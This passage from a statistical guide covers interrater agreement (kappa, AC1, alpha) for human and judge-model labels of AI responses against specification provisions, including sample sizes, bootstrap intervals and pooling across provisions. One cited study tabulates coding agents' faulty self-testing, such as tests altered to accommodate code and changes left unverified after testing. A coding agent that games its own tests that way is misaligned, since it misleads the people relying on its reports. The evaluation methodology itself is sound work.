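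A different benchmark can reverse the ranking of the coefficients. *Chance-Corrected Interrater Agreement Statistics for Two-Rater Dichotomous Responses*, a review by Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, describes a simulation that compared five coefficients with d-prime, a measure of how well raters can tell whether something is present. The simulated raters differed in expertise, attention and their tendency to favor one label. The simulation supported using Cohen's kappa and the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels.

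Menzner and Leidner used simulations only to illustrate how the coefficients behave. When three or more annotators chose labels at random, with a 20% chance of a positive label, the average was about 0 for the Fleiss-type kappa, 0.36 for Brennan-Prediger and 0.53 for AC1. When the annotators instead copied the correct label with a 10% error rate, the averages were 0.52, 0.64 and 0.71. AC1 was only 0.18 higher with 90% accurate labels than with random ones. They don't consider either result a failure of AC1, because zero means something different for each coefficient.

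Evidence from real raters is less favorable to chance correction in general. In a controlled experiment, *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) found that six chance-adjusted coefficients were often worse than raw agreement at estimating reliability, defined as the agreement that remains without random rating. This target is close to Gwet's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people guess reluctantly, when a case is hard, so coefficients should estimate chance from task difficulty instead of label rates. This supports Gwet's distinction between easy and hard cases but not his method of estimating how many cases are hard.

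### What each coefficient answers

Both values can be correct for the independent raters with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.85. In Gwet's model, they could be two people who each recognize 86 of every 100 responses as compliant, flip a coin on the other 14 and never see a real violation. AC1 is high because they agree without guessing on most responses, while kappa is 0 because their flags are random and therefore worthless.

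AC1 estimates how often raters agree once chance agreements are excluded, assuming that raters choose either label with equal probability when unsure and are always right when sure. Kappa measures whether raters distinguish violations from compliant responses in the same way. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient only rescales raw agreement.

For a provision that models rarely violate, what kappa measures usually matters more than what AC1 measures. Suppose Gwet's model describes A and B exactly and they are equally likely to guess. Each then guesses on about 11% of responses, and about 2% of the responses are real violations. Their true reliability by Gwet's definition is 0.889, but about 5 of each rater's 7 flags are on compliant responses. A developer who plans to retrain a model on the flagged responses would therefore learn more from kappa and violation-specific agreement. AC1 could serve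 a developer who only wants to know whether a second rater would usually return the same verdict, although raw agreement measures that more directly.

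## How many responses and raters a single provision needs

How many responses and raters a team needs for one provision depends on whether it wants to measure how well individual raters agree, using kappa, alpha or AC1, or to get usable labels by combining several raters' votes on each response. Three raters per response can be enough for one purpose and too few for the other. Labeling more responses makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't improve the label on any one response. Adding raters makes each combined label more reliable, but it doesn't raise the true kappa, which describes how well one rater agrees with another.

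### The reliability of a combined label

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies it to the length of benchmarks. It also works for raters. If $\kappa$ is the agreement between individual raters, the reliability of the average vote of $m$ raters is

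$$R_m = \frac{m\kappa}{1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

Reliability here is the expected correlation between the vote shares of two separate panels, each with $m$ raters from the same pool. At a kappa of 0.4, reliability is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 with three raters per panel and 2.4/3.0 = 0.80 with six.

| Kappa between individual raters | Reliability with 3 raters | Reliability with 5 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
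|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

Raters A and B had a kappa of 0.23 on the provision they labeled, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require 14 raters per response. Rewriting the provision would probably take less work.

The formula applies to the share of raters who vote "violation". A majority verdict is less reliable because it discards the difference between a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote. The size of the loss depends on how the disagreement is spread over the responses. Suppose each response has its own probability of being flagged by a random rater, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average probability is 10% and kappa between individual raters is 0.4, the vote shares of two three-person panels correlate at 0.67, but their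 majority verdicts have a kappa of only 0.53. With five raters per panel, the figures are 0.77 and 0.60. Majority voting with three raters also lowers the violation rate in this example from 10% to 8.1%, because the majority overrules more "violation" votes than "compliant" votes.

Like high agreement, a high $R_m$ doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a larger panel only repeats a shared misreading more consistently.

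### How many responses two raters must label

For two raters, Donner and Eliasziw published a formula in 1992 for the sampling variance of kappa. With $n$ responses and a violation rate of $p$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{1-\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa) + \frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2p(1-p)}\right]$$

It assumes that the responses are independent, that both raters flag equally often and that the sample is large. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so a team can choose the width it wants and solve for $n$. For a kappa of 0.4, a violation rate of 10% and an interval of plus or minus 0.1:

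$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \times 0.6\left[0.12 + \frac{0.64}{0.18}\right] = 384.16 \times 2.205 \approx 847$$

If half of the labels were violations, the same precision would need about 323 responses. The next table gives the number of responses needed for plus or minus 0.1 in other cases. An interval twice as wide needs a quarter as many responses.

| Violation rate | Kappa 0.4 | Kappa 0.6 | Kappa 0.8 |
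|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 323 | 246 | 138 |
| 20% | 489 | 391 | 221 |
| 10% | 847 | 705 | 401 |
| 5% | 1,580 | 1,346 | 767 |
| 2% | 3,791 | 3,281 | 1,872 |

When violations are rare, the number of violations matters much more than the number of responses. In the column for a kappa of 0.4, each rater would flag about 85 responses at a violation rate of 10%, 79 at 5% and 76 at 2%. For a margin of plus or minus 0.2, about 20 flags per rater are enough. A team that doesn't know the violation rate could keep labeling until each rater has flagged about 20 responses, although stopping at a fixed number of flags slightly changes the statistics.

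Several published tools do these calculations. Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) has sample-size tables that medical researchers still use. Donner and Rotondi's *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (2010) bases the sample size on the lower end of the interval, which suits a team that must rule out poor agreement. For example, a team that expects a kappa of 0.6 at a violation rate of 10%, and wants the interval to stay above 0.4, needs about 176 responses with two raters. Rotondi's free software package *kappaSize* (2018) handles two to six raters.

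Cohen's original variance formula is simple and still popular, but it treats chance agreement as a known constant. At a kappa of 0.4, it correctly gives 323 responses when the labels are evenly split, but at a violation rate of 10% it gives 1,142 instead of 847. Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, accept it only as a rough first approximation. They also warn that a study with the calculated number of responses will get a confidence interval as narrow as planned only about half the time, because the width depends on the data. They recommend raising the sample size until the probability of a narrow enough interval is at least 80%.

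A team that only has to decide whether agreement is acceptable needs fewer responses. Cesana and Antonelli consider testing against a kappa of 0 uninteresting and suggest a minimum of at least 0.4. In one of their examples, where the true kappa is 0.7 and the raters use the two labels in a 60–40 split, a study needs 66 or 67 responses to have an 80% chance of showing that kappa exceeds 0.4. At a violation rate of 10%, the same calculation with the variance above gives about 172 responses.

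All of these calculations require a guess at kappa and the violation rate before the study begins. AgreeStat's *Sample Size Calculations* avoids some of this guesswork by planning for the largest variance a coefficient is likely to have. For kappa, this still requires choosing the lowest plausible violation rate, because the variance above grows without limit as violations become rarer. A small pilot study or an existing judge model's violation rate can provide a starting value.

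### Adding raters to each response

Adding a third rater raises the number of rater pairs per response from one to three, so each response provides more information about agreement. The gain is less than threefold because the pairs share raters and judge the same response.

The variance for $m$ raters follows from the formula for Fleiss' kappa. For each response, let $d$ be the share of rater pairs that disagree and $v$ the share of raters who vote "violation". Kappa depends only on the averages of $d$ and $v$ over all responses, so a standard approximation for large samples gives its variance. With $q = p(1-p)$:

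$$n\,\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{4q^2} + \frac{(1-\kappa)^2(1-2p)^2\,\text{Var}(v)}{q^2} - \frac{(1-\kappa)(1-2p)\,\text{Cov}(d,v)}{q^2}$$

With two raters this gives the same result as Donner and Eliasziw's formula. With three or more, the answer also depends on how the votes are distributed. Under the beta distribution with a violation rate of 10% and a kappa of 0.4, three raters would cast no violation votes on 81.0% of responses, one on 10.9%, two on 5.3% and three on 2.8%. The variance of $d$ is then 0.0603, the variance of $v$ is 0.0540 and their covariance is 0.0370. The three terms are

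$$1.862 + 1.536 - 2.194 = 1.204$$

An interval of plus or minus 0.2 therefore takes $1.204 \times (1.96/0.2)^2$, or 116 responses. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

| Raters per response | Responses for ±0.2 | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 212 | 424 |
| 3 | 116 | 348 |
| 4 | 86 | 344 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Unlimited | 34 | – |

Using three raters instead of two nearly halves the number of responses needed and saves 76 labels. The total number of labels hardly changes between three and five raters, then rises. Even with unlimited raters, the team would need about 34 responses, because it can't tell from a handful of responses how people apply the provision to the rest.

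The number of responses that three raters must label depends on the assumption of a beta distribution. With other distributions that have the same violation rate and kappa, it can be anywhere from 89 to 171. It is 89 if about a fifth of the responses are contentious, with each rater flagging them 46% of the time, and nobody ever flags the others. It is 171 if about 4% are obvious violations that everyone flags and each rater flags the rest at random 6% of the time. Three raters would then give 513 labels, more than the 424 needed from two raters, who must label 212 responses whatever the distribution. A third rater therefore reduces the total number of labels if people disagree about a group of difficult responses, but can increase it if the disagreements are mostly slips of attention.

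Costs other than labeling can also change the best design. If obtaining and checking a response costs as much as one label, the total costs for two, three, four and five raters are equivalent to 636, 464, 430 and 432 labels, so a panel of four or five is cheapest. Walter, Eliasziw and Donner, in *Sample size and optimal designs for reliability studies*, developed a method for finding the number of subjects a reliability study needs. Shoukri, Asyali and Walter, in *Issues of Cost and Efficiency in the Design of Reliability Studies*, derived the split between subjects and repeated measurements that gives the most precise estimate. They included costs only for continuous measurements, so their results don't transfer directly to compliance labels.

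The table also treats every label as coming from a new rater. In practice the same three people might label all 116 responses, and one unusually strict person would then affect every row. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated studies of different sizes that compared two AI models, using 107,620 social media comments that raters had labeled for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored who had labeled what, 500 ratings were enough to show that one model was more accurate than the other. When it kept each batch's raters together, 2,500 were needed. The fivefold increase applies to model comparisons and doesn't carry over to kappa, but accounting for repeated raters probably increases the number of labels needed for kappa too. A team that wants to generalize to new raters should spread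 the work over a larger pool, even if each response still gets only three labels.

### More responses or more raters

Recent research on AI evaluation seems to give conflicting advice on how to spend a labeling budget. Evaluations usually collect one to five labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that this is often too few and that results often need more than ten to reflect the range of human opinion. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating translated documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

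The conflict mostly disappears once it is clear what each study measured. Korn and Welty summarize Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, who simulated comparisons between a model that answers exactly as human raters do and a slightly worse one. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500. On two datasets with two labels each, the best design depended on the measure:

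| Dataset | Measure | Total ratings needed | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Accuracy against the most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Distance between vote shares | 1,000 | 120 |
| Offensive text | Accuracy against the most common label | 2,500 | 2 |
| Offensive text | Distance between vote shares | 1,000 | 140 |

The designs with 120 or 140 ratings per item cover only seven or eight items. That was enough to tell the simulated models apart, because the worse model's answers differed from the raters' answers on every item. These designs would be bad for studying a provision, because in the earlier calculation, estimating kappa to within 0.2 required 34 responses even with unlimited raters.

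The datasets also differ from typical compliance labels. The beta distributions that Pandita and colleagues fitted to them imply a kappa between individual raters of about 0.27 for the toxic comments and 0.10 for the offensive text. In both datasets, the rarer label makes up at least 32% of labels. Raters on a clear provision should agree more often and flag far fewer responses, so an eleventh rating would usually add little.

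A team that wants the share of responses that violate a provision should therefore label more responses with few raters each. If it wants to know how divided people are about particular responses, perhaps because it is revising the provision, it is worth having ten or more raters label a small number of difficult cases. An agreement study needs at least two raters per response but gains little from more than about five.

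Comparing levels of agreement can take fewer responses than estimating them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a judge model can replace a human rater. The test repeatedly draws panels of three human labels per item, replaces one label with the judge's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. The default margin allows a drop from 0.4 to 0.34, for example. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100.

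The test can use a margin of 0.06 even though 100 responses with three raters would leave an interval of about plus or minus 0.22 in the example above. The two panels contain the same items and share two of the three labels on each, so much of the sampling error cancels out when they are compared. Passing the test shows that the judge agrees with the panel about as well as a person does, but it doesn't give a precise value for the panel's own agreement.

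Ranking provisions is also easier than measuring each one. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored the ambiguity of 20 policies on campus speech, using 20 cases per policy and 30 language models as raters. Rankings from random subsets with 10 cases and 10 raters had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the full data. The correlation passed 0.9 at about 15 cases and 8 raters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same data as the full ranking. Still, a team that only wants to know which provisions to rewrite first could start with a similarly small study.

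### What 20 responses can show

With 20 responses per provision, three raters, a violation rate of 10% and a kappa of 0.4, the formula gives an interval of about plus or minus 0.48, or from −0.08 to 0.88. This range is consistent with both random flagging and excellent agreement. The interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a large sample and 20 responses would contain about two violations.

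If 5% of responses violate a provision, a random sample of 20 has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of containing no violations. It takes 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single violation is still far too few for estimating agreement.

Existing compliance tests are even smaller per provision. Model Spec Evals has about 2.6 prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe chose to cover more clauses rather than write more prompts for each because OpenAI has other evaluations for targeted issues. The test has about 53 responses per clause, but they come from so few prompts that the count must be adjusted for correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. A common adjustment divides the number of responses by $1 + (b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is that correlation. With 20 responses per prompt, 53 responses are equivalent to about 18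 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1 and about 5 if it is 0.5. An agreement study should therefore use many prompts, with one response to each, where possible.

The human study by Ahmed and colleagues had only three responses per statement, far too few to calculate kappa for any one of them.

Precise agreement figures for every provision would take a lot of labeling. At 116 responses per clause and three raters per response, the 225 clauses in Model Spec Evals would require 26,100 responses and 78,300 labels, or 1,305 hours of work at one minute per label. Most teams will have to choose a few provisions to measure this precisely, such as those where a wrong label would do the most harm or where a small pilot study found many disputes.

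A sample size from a published table is reliable only if the table's assumptions fit the study. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* (2024), Campagna, Lauri and colleagues had three physicians look for infections in scans of hip and knee replacements. They took their sample size of 59 patients from Sim and Wright's tables, using the entry for a test against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power. In the first reading, one physician called 5 scans positive and the other two called 4 each. AC1 was 0.90, and Campagna and colleagues concluded that agreement was excellent.

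The published counts and the AC1 imply that the physicians split on 8 of the 59 scans and that all three agreed on a positive scan at most once. Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.34. With so few positive scans, even a kappa of 0.50 between two physicians would have had an interval of plus or minus 0.42. The study was large enough to show that the physicians usually agreed when a scan was negative, but it had too few positive scans to show whether they could agree on an infection.

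### Oversampling suspected violations

When violations are rare, raters spend most of their time on responses that nobody would flag. A team can save labels by first screening a large set of responses with a cheap method, such as a judge model or a keyword search, and then labeling a larger share of the suspicious responses than of the rest. Raters will then probably also see enough violations to show whether they agree on them.

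Suppose a team collects 2,000 responses and the screen marks 200 as suspected violations. Raters A and B label a random 100 of these and a random 100 of the other 1,800:

| | 100 suspected | 100 others | All 200, unweighted | Reweighted to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compliant | 52 | 92 | 144 | 1,760 |
| Only A flags | 14 | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| Only B flags | 14 | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| Both violation | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
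| **Violation rate** | **34%** | **4%** | **19%** | **7%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.38** | **−0.04** | **0.42** | **0.23** |

Kappa for the 200 labeled responses is 0.42, nearly twice the value for the full set, even though A and B are no better at rating. Kappa is higher because the sample contains far more violations, which lowers chance agreement from 0.87 to 0.69. Raw agreement also falls, from 0.90 to 0.82, but by much less. Violation-specific agreement rises from 0.29 in the full set to 0.53 in the sample, so using it instead of kappa doesn't avoid the problem.

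To reweight, the team counts each labeled response once for every response it represents. A labeled suspect represents 200/100 = 2 responses, and each of the others represents 1,800/100 = 18. For example, only A flagged 14 of the labeled suspects and 4 of the others, which count as 14 × 2 + 4 × 18 = 100 responses. The team then calculates kappa from the weighted counts in the usual way. In this example, the weighted counts have the same proportions as A and B's original table, so kappa is again 0.23.

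Averaging the two groups' kappas would be wrong, because each kappa leaves out the agreement that comes from the difference between the groups. Weighted by group size, 0.38 and −0.04 average to almost exactly 0. The team has to apply the weights to the table before calculating the coefficient.

For 200 random responses, the interval around 0.23 would be about plus or minus 0.23. Oversampling narrows it to about plus or minus 0.15, which would take more than 400 random responses. The formulas for random samples don't apply to a reweighted table, so the team has to calculate the variance in each group separately and then combine the results.

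The reweighted kappa depends heavily on the group that looks safe. The 8 disputed responses among the 100 others account for 144 of the 200 disputes in the reweighted table. If A and B had both flagged one of the responses in this group that they both passed, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.31. A team that skips this group, or labels only a few responses from it, can't recover the kappa for ordinary responses and would also miss any violations that the screen systematically overlooks.

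The screen should not use the labels from the agreement study. Selecting responses because rater A had flagged them would inflate A's violation rate in the sample but not B's. Raters should see the two groups mixed in random order, without knowing which group each response belongs to, because people who expect many violations may flag more.

Reweighting requires a known chance of selection for every response, and not all enriched samples have one. SpecEval picked its prompts evenly across a judge's scores from a larger stored pool. Ahmed and colleagues could therefore calculate weights that restore the pool's mix of scores, although a model wrote the prompts and the pool doesn't represent ordinary use. The hypothetical responses that OpenAI used to check its rubrics have no natural frequency, so no weights could turn agreement on them into a figure for real responses. Such responses can still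 show whether raters recognize a clear violation, but a study that uses them should report the share of violations in the set next to the coefficient.

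## Confidence intervals and comparison across provisions

After labeling, a team can calculate the interval from the labels instead of a planning formula. The simplest general method is the bootstrap. For the panel that labeled 100 responses, a computer draws 100 of those responses at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates kappa on the drawn responses and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these kappa values form the interval. The same procedure works for alpha, AC1 and violation-specific agreement.

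### Resampling whole responses

Each draw must take a whole response with all its labels. Drawing single labels from the whole table would break the link between labels on the same response, and kappa would be near 0 in every resample. Drawing three labels with replacement from each response's own three would inflate kappa, because any two draws would pick the same rater's label a third of the time and match automatically. The panel's kappa would then average about 0.65 instead of 0.48.

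*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of 81 kinds of study with 50 to 200 items each. Confidence intervals computed by resampling whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time, for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. The simulations did not cover very uneven label frequencies, so the result is less reassuring for a provision that models rarely violate.

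Krippendorff's bootstrap, which Andrew Hayes's macro for SPSS and SAS implements, did much worse. In trials with 100 items, its intervals contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time. It resamples pairs of labels instead of whole responses, and it keeps expected disagreement fixed at its original value. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) found that fixing expected disagreement makes intervals far too narrow for small sets of numerical scores. When violations are rare, it can widen the intervals instead. For the panel, it raises the standard error from 0.12 to 0.14. Disputed responses also add violation labels, so observed and expected disagreement tend to rise together and partly cancel out, which fixing expected disagreement prevents.

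Hughes also found that resampling whole rows gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few rows. His alternative is a jackknife, which leaves out one row at a time and measures how much the result changes. On a table of 12 items, the usual interval for alpha was 0.46 to 1.00 and the jackknife interval was 0.23 to 0.95. His evidence that the jackknife intervals have the right width comes from numerical scores, so it may not carry over to compliance labels.

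For raters A and B, about 13% of resamples contain neither of the two responses that both raters flagged. Kappa is zero or negative in those resamples, so the lower end of the interval is at or below zero. The interval describes how much kappa would vary if the same two people labeled other responses. It excludes the variation that new raters would add.

### Several responses to one prompt

If a model answered each prompt several times, the team should resample prompts and keep all the responses to each one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) does this for a judge model that chose among four answers per prompt. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* resamples whole conversations to calculate intervals for weighted kappa.

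Suppose A and B's 100 responses were five answers to each of 20 prompts, and both shared flags were on answers to the same prompt. If we resample whole prompts, 36% of resamples will lack both flags, compared with 13% if we resample responses individually. The two flags amount to one piece of evidence, so the true uncertainty is larger than resampling individual responses suggests. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked models by comparing their research proposals in pairs, and resampling groups of related pairs widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

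Some analysts resample the clusters and then resample the observations within each one. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) advises against the second step when estimating how similar observations within a cluster are, because drawing the same observation twice makes them look more alike.

The method needs a reasonable number of prompts. Model Spec Evals has two or three per clause, and three prompts can produce only 10 different resamples. No resampling method could give a useful interval for a clause with so few prompts.

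### When there are no violation labels

Kappa is undefined in any resample without a violation label. If 5 of 100 responses were flagged by at least one rater, about 0.6% of resamples have no violation label. The share rises to 5% with 3 flagged responses and 37% with one.

Setting kappa to 0 or 1 in these resamples would invent data. Dropping them is acceptable if they are few and the study reports how many. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar problem with a regression on rare harmful responses and reports excluding 26 of 1,000 resamples. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the results at each end. If more than 2.5% of resamples are undefined, the ends of the interval could depend entirely on how the team treats them, so it is better to give the counts without an interval.

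The bootstrap can also fail without warning. Suppose two raters label 20 responses and both flag the same one. Kappa is 1 in every resample that contains this response and undefined in the other 36%. Software that drops the undefined resamples would report an interval from 1 to 1, based on a single violation.

If raters label no responses as violating a provision, AC1 can still be computed, but it is 1 in every bootstrap resample, so its confidence interval runs from 1 to 1 however few responses they labeled.

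For such a provision, a study should report the number of responses next to the undefined kappa. *Adapting the SPOTLIGHT Virtual Audit Tool to assess food and activity environments* reported percent agreement for every item but left out kappa for items that nobody observed. The team can also put an upper bound on the flag rate. If both raters passed 100 independent responses, the team can be 95% confident that they would flag fewer than 3% of similar responses.

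Adding half a response to each cell of the table, a common fix for zero counts, is not a good way to calculate kappa. If two raters both passed all 100 responses, it would give a kappa of 0.50, due entirely to the added halves.

### The standard error in many software packages

Many programs also print a standard error for Fleiss' kappa, but it is often the wrong one for a confidence interval. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (2020) traces it to a 1979 paper by Fleiss, Nee and Landis, who derived it assuming that all ratings are random. It is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero, but SPSS and an R package implemented it, and researchers have widely used it for intervals.

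With two labels, the 1979 variance simplifies to $2/(n\,m(m-1))$ for $n$ responses and $m$ raters. It depends on neither kappa nor the violation rate, so it can't reflect how little information a few violations provide.

Gwet's replacement gives each response its own value, chosen so that the values average to kappa:

$$\kappa_i^* = \frac{P_i - p_e}{1 - p_e} - 2(1 - \kappa)\,\frac{e_i - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

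$P_i$ is the share of rater pairs that agree on response $i$, as before. $e_i$ is the chance that a random label from the whole table matches a random label on that response. The first term measures agreement on the response, and the second corrects for its effect on the estimate of chance agreement. The variance of kappa is the sample variance of these values divided by $n$. For the panel of three, the values are:

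| Violation votes | Responses | Value for each response | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | −1.94 | 31.6% |
| 2 | 4 | −0.03 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.24 | 67.6% |

The standard error is 0.122, which gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.72. The 1979 formula gives 0.058 and an interval from 0.36 to 0.59, less than half as wide. Two thirds of the variance comes from the three responses that everyone flagged, so the estimate would change considerably with one more or one fewer of them.

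Gwet tested both formulas on samples of 10 to 50 items from a simulated population with seven raters, five categories and a true kappa of 0.56. Intervals from the old formula contained the true value 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for the new formula. The five categories were about equally common in the simulation, so the new formula probably performs worse when samples are small and violations are rare.

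The old formula can mislead even in the test it was designed for. For A and B it gives a standard error of 0.10, so their kappa of 0.23 is 2.3 standard errors above zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.01. But two people who each flagged 7 of 100 responses at random would flag at least two of the same responses 7.5% of the time. The large-sample formula is unreliable here because so few shared flags are expected.

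### How pooling provisions creates agreement

Since each provision has so few violations, it is tempting to combine all provisions and calculate one kappa. This can produce agreement where there is none. Suppose two raters label 400 responses under each of two provisions, with violation rates of 5% and 60%, and flag responses independently within each:

| | Provision 1 | Provision 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
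| Both compliant | 361 | 64 | 425 |
| Only the first rater flags | 19 | 96 | 115 |
| Only the second rater flags | 19 | 96 | 115 |
| Both violation | 1 | 144 | 145 |
| Violation rate | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Raw agreement | 0.905 | 0.520 | 0.713 |
| Chance agreement | 0.905 | 0.520 | 0.561 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.00** | **0.00** | **0.34** |

The pooled kappa of 0.34 is positive because both raters know that the second provision is broken more often. They could get the same result without reading any responses, by randomly flagging 5% under the first provision and 60% under the second. When raters flag independently within each provision, pooled kappa is the variance of the violation rates across provisions divided by the total variance of the labels, here 0.0756/0.2194.

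The pooled figure measures how well the raters agree on violations across the whole test set, but it doesn't show whether any particular provision is clear. Combining groups was correct when A and B labeled suspected violations and other responses separately, because both groups belonged to the same provision and the study wanted one figure for it.

Published results show how large the effect can be. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had three judge models check 249 failed attempts by coding agents for six kinds of faulty self-testing. They reported each category separately. Their figures are precise enough to work out how many cases divided the judges:

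| Fault | Share of labels | Cases that divided the judges | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test coverage | 68.1% | 63 | 0.612 |
| Generic consistency checks | 66.1% | 56 | 0.665 |
| Non-independent verification | 23.4% | 36 | 0.731 |
| Test accommodation | 10.0% | 19 | 0.718 |
| Unverified change after testing | 4.7% | 4 | 0.880 |
| Ineffective test assertions | 3.1% | 10 | 0.551 |

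If Hamdi and colleagues had pooled the six categories, Fleiss' kappa would have been 0.80, higher than the separate kappas for five of them. Much of that agreement would come from all three judges marking inadequate coverage often and ineffective assertions rarely.

### Alternatives to a pooled coefficient

A table like this one, with a row for each provision, requires the fewest assumptions. Each row should also give the number of responses, the number that at least one rater flagged, and a confidence interval. The table is informative only if each provision has enough violations to support its own estimate, and many provisions will not have enough.

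A stratified kappa summarizes several provisions without counting the differences between their violation rates as agreement. To calculate it, we total the observed disagreements within each provision, divide by the total expected by chance within each provision, and subtract the result from 1. In the two-provision example, both totals are 230, so stratified kappa is 0. For the six faults above, it is 0.68, compared with a pooled kappa of 0.80. As a descriptive average, stratified kappa doesn't require the provisions to have equal kappas, but it gives the most weight to those with violation rates near 50%.

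A common coefficient assumes that the true value is the same for every provision. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) presents a test of this assumption for AC1. The test fits a single AC1 to all the provisions, lets each have its own violation rate, and measures how far the observed counts depart from that fit. It assumes two equally strict raters, two possible labels, and independent data across provisions.

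They applied it to a study in which an eye surgeon and a photograph reading center looked for retinal damage in patients with four grades of disease:

| Grade | Patients | Damage found by both | Found by one | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 75 | 1 | 9 | 0.117 | 0.861 |
| D1 | 60 | 6 | 8 | 0.520 | 0.815 |
| D2 | 70 | 5 | 11 | 0.384 | 0.789 |
| D3 | 45 | 3 | 9 | 0.280 | 0.723 |

The test found no significant difference in AC1 (p = 0.56), and the common AC1 was 0.81, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.86. The corresponding test for kappa found no significant difference either (p = 0.44), although kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. Honda and Ohyama consider AC1 more stable because its values differ less. But C3 has the highest AC1 mainly because damage was rare there. The surgeon and the reading center agreed on only one of the 10 cases that either reported.

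A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that provisions are alike. In simulations with evenly split labels, the test detected a difference between an AC1 of 0.3 and one of 0.6 only 38% of the time with 50 items per group, and 57% of the time with 80.

The choice of coefficient also determines whether two provisions count as having equal agreement. The two provisions in the pooling example both have a kappa of 0, but their AC1 values are 0.90 and 0.08. A large enough study would reject the hypothesis of a common AC1, although under both provisions the raters agree no more often than they would if they assigned the same proportions of ratings independently.

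Researchers who combine kappas from several studies often weight each one by its precision, as *The Clinical Usefulness of Tuberculin Skin Test versus Interferon-Gamma Release Assays* did for two tuberculosis tests. This is risky for provisions with few violations. If each rater flagged only one response, and it was the same one, kappa is 1 and its estimated variance is 0, so that provision would get infinite weight.

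If raters judge the same responses under several provisions, the kappa coefficients for those provisions are not independent. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) offers a test for this case. In its bootstrap version, each resample uses the same clusters, such as prompts, for every provision and recalculates all the kappas together to estimate their covariances. The test assumes that the kappas' joint distribution is roughly normal, which is doubtful when violations are rare.

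### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate estimates and a common one. It assumes that the true kappas vary around an average and that nothing known in advance indicates which provisions should be above or below it. The estimated kappas vary more than the true ones, because each also contains sampling error. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the correction for the abilities of AI models, which works for provisions too: subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. The remainder, $\tau^2$, estimates how much the true kappas vary, and each estimate then moves toward the average $\bar\kappa$:

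$$\tilde\kappa_j = w_j\hat\kappa_j + (1 - w_j)\bar\kappa \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_j^2}$$

Suppose the average is 0.50 and $\tau$ is 0.15. One provision has an estimated kappa of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.24, which is roughly what two raters would get from 40 responses at a 10% violation rate. Another has an estimated kappa of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.08, from about 350 responses. The first estimate gets a weight of 0.28 and moves to 0.42, while the second gets a weight of 0.78 and moves only to 0.34. The second provision is now the stronger candidate for rewriting, although its original kappa was higher.

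The assumption about prior knowledge is questionable if a specification mixes flat bans with rules that balance competing principles, because pulling both toward one average would make the balancing rules look clearer than they are. A team can estimate a separate average for each kind of rule. It should also publish the unadjusted estimates, because the adjusted figure for a provision with almost no violations comes mostly from other provisions' data.

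### Ranking provisions by kappa

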